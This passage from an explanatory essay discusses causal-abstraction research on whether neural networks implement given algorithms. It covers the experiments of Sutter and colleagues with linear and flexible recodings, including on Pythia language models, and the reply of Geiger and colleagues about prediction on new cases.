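The last assumption makes the theorem similar to Putnam's weaker result, because the theorem then implies that a network with the right behaviour implements any algorithm with that behaviour. The information preserved in each layer also serves the same purpose as Chalmers's list of inputs. Chalmers's requirement of separate regions would rule out the construction, because the new variables can depend on a whole layer at once. But it would also rule out the harmless rotation that Geiger and others needed for a trained network.

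#### The experiments

The theorem shows only that a suitable recoding exists. Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such recodings by training them. They measured success as the percentage of interventions after which the network gave the answer the algorithm would give.

They began with the same task of comparing two pairs, using a small network with three layers of 16 units. With linear recodings, which include rotations, the algorithm that compares both pairs fitted the early layers much better than the third. With more flexible recodings, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. The flexible recodings scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

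A third algorithm, which only copies the first object before working out the answer in one step, stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, with every kind of recoding. Given 1000 examples, a flexible recoding could reach over 99% on those same examples, but with 1.28 million it didn't get above 55%. So a recoding may exist even if no one can find it by training. Sutter and colleagues had no such trouble with the other two algorithms, though Geiger and colleagues write as if the difficulty had been general.

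Another experiment is more worrying because the researchers knew which algorithm the network used. The network received three pairs of items and had to answer "yes" if the items matched in the middle pair and in at least one other pair. The researchers trained it specifically to work out whether the first and middle pairs both matched, and whether the middle and last pairs both matched. In the second layer, linear recodings fitted this algorithm perfectly but scored only about 75% for a different algorithm that checks the middle pair separately. With flexible recodings, the difference almost disappeared.

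Sutter and colleagues then tested four language models, networks trained to predict the next word of a text, from the Pythia family. The models had between 31 million and 410 million weights. Each model read short stories and had to name the person who receives an object. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and chooses the first or the second. Only the two largest models learned the task, but flexible recodings matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match reached 100% on models with random weights.

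The largest model began to succeed at the task only after about 3000 training steps, but the most flexible recoding scored nearly 100% from the start. The linear recoding's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This suggests that the linear recoding was measuring something in the model, while the flexible one could supply what the model lacked.

### Prediction on new cases

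Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep their definition of implementation. They say that if we only want to control one network on a fixed set of inputs, even a strange recoding gives us everything a causal explanation should. But we usually want to know what a system will do in cases nobody has tried, or after it has learned something new. They argue that a claim about implementation explains a system's behaviour well only if it helps us predict such cases.

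Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces, and we think she does it the way the XNOR circuit does. If she can also tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, she should be able to compare pairs of arrows without learning a new method. If she can't, we were wrong about the method. Jing Huang and others made similar predictions about language models in a 2025 study that Geiger and colleagues cite. Using only linear recodings, they found variables inside the models that helped predict how the models would handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

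Sutter and colleagues found some support for this reply in their own results. In their main experiment with language models, they could match the algorithm even to the largest model with random weights. The test sentences in that experiment were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When they repeated it with entirely different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to that model. On the trained model, a flexible recoding still worked perfectly and a linear one fairly well. The result of such a test therefore depends on how much the new cases differ from the training cases.

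Prediction may be less useful for choosing between two algorithms when a network performs its task well. The two algorithms for comparing three pairs give the same answer to every input, so testing the network on new inputs won't distinguish them as long as it answers correctly. We would have to compare what they predict about the network's mistakes, or about its behavior after damage or further training. Flexible recodings matched both algorithms to the network on new examples, but Sutter and colleagues didn't try those harder tests on it.

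Researchers could avoid the problem by allowing only linear recodings, but they disagree about whether this is justified. A linear recoding is simple enough that the next layer of a network could easily use the information it extracts. But Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small networks that store a sequence of symbols partly in the sizes of their values, so that no linear recoding can separate the symbols. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a large trained language model that plays a causal role and requires a non-linear recoding, though this could be because most researchers have looked only for linear recodings.

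Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear recodings for the task with names but say they can't justify this formally. They know of no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. Once someone has chosen a family of recodings, it is a matter of fact whether any of them matches a given network with a given algorithm. It remains open whether the choice of family is also a matter of fact or depends on what we want to explain.
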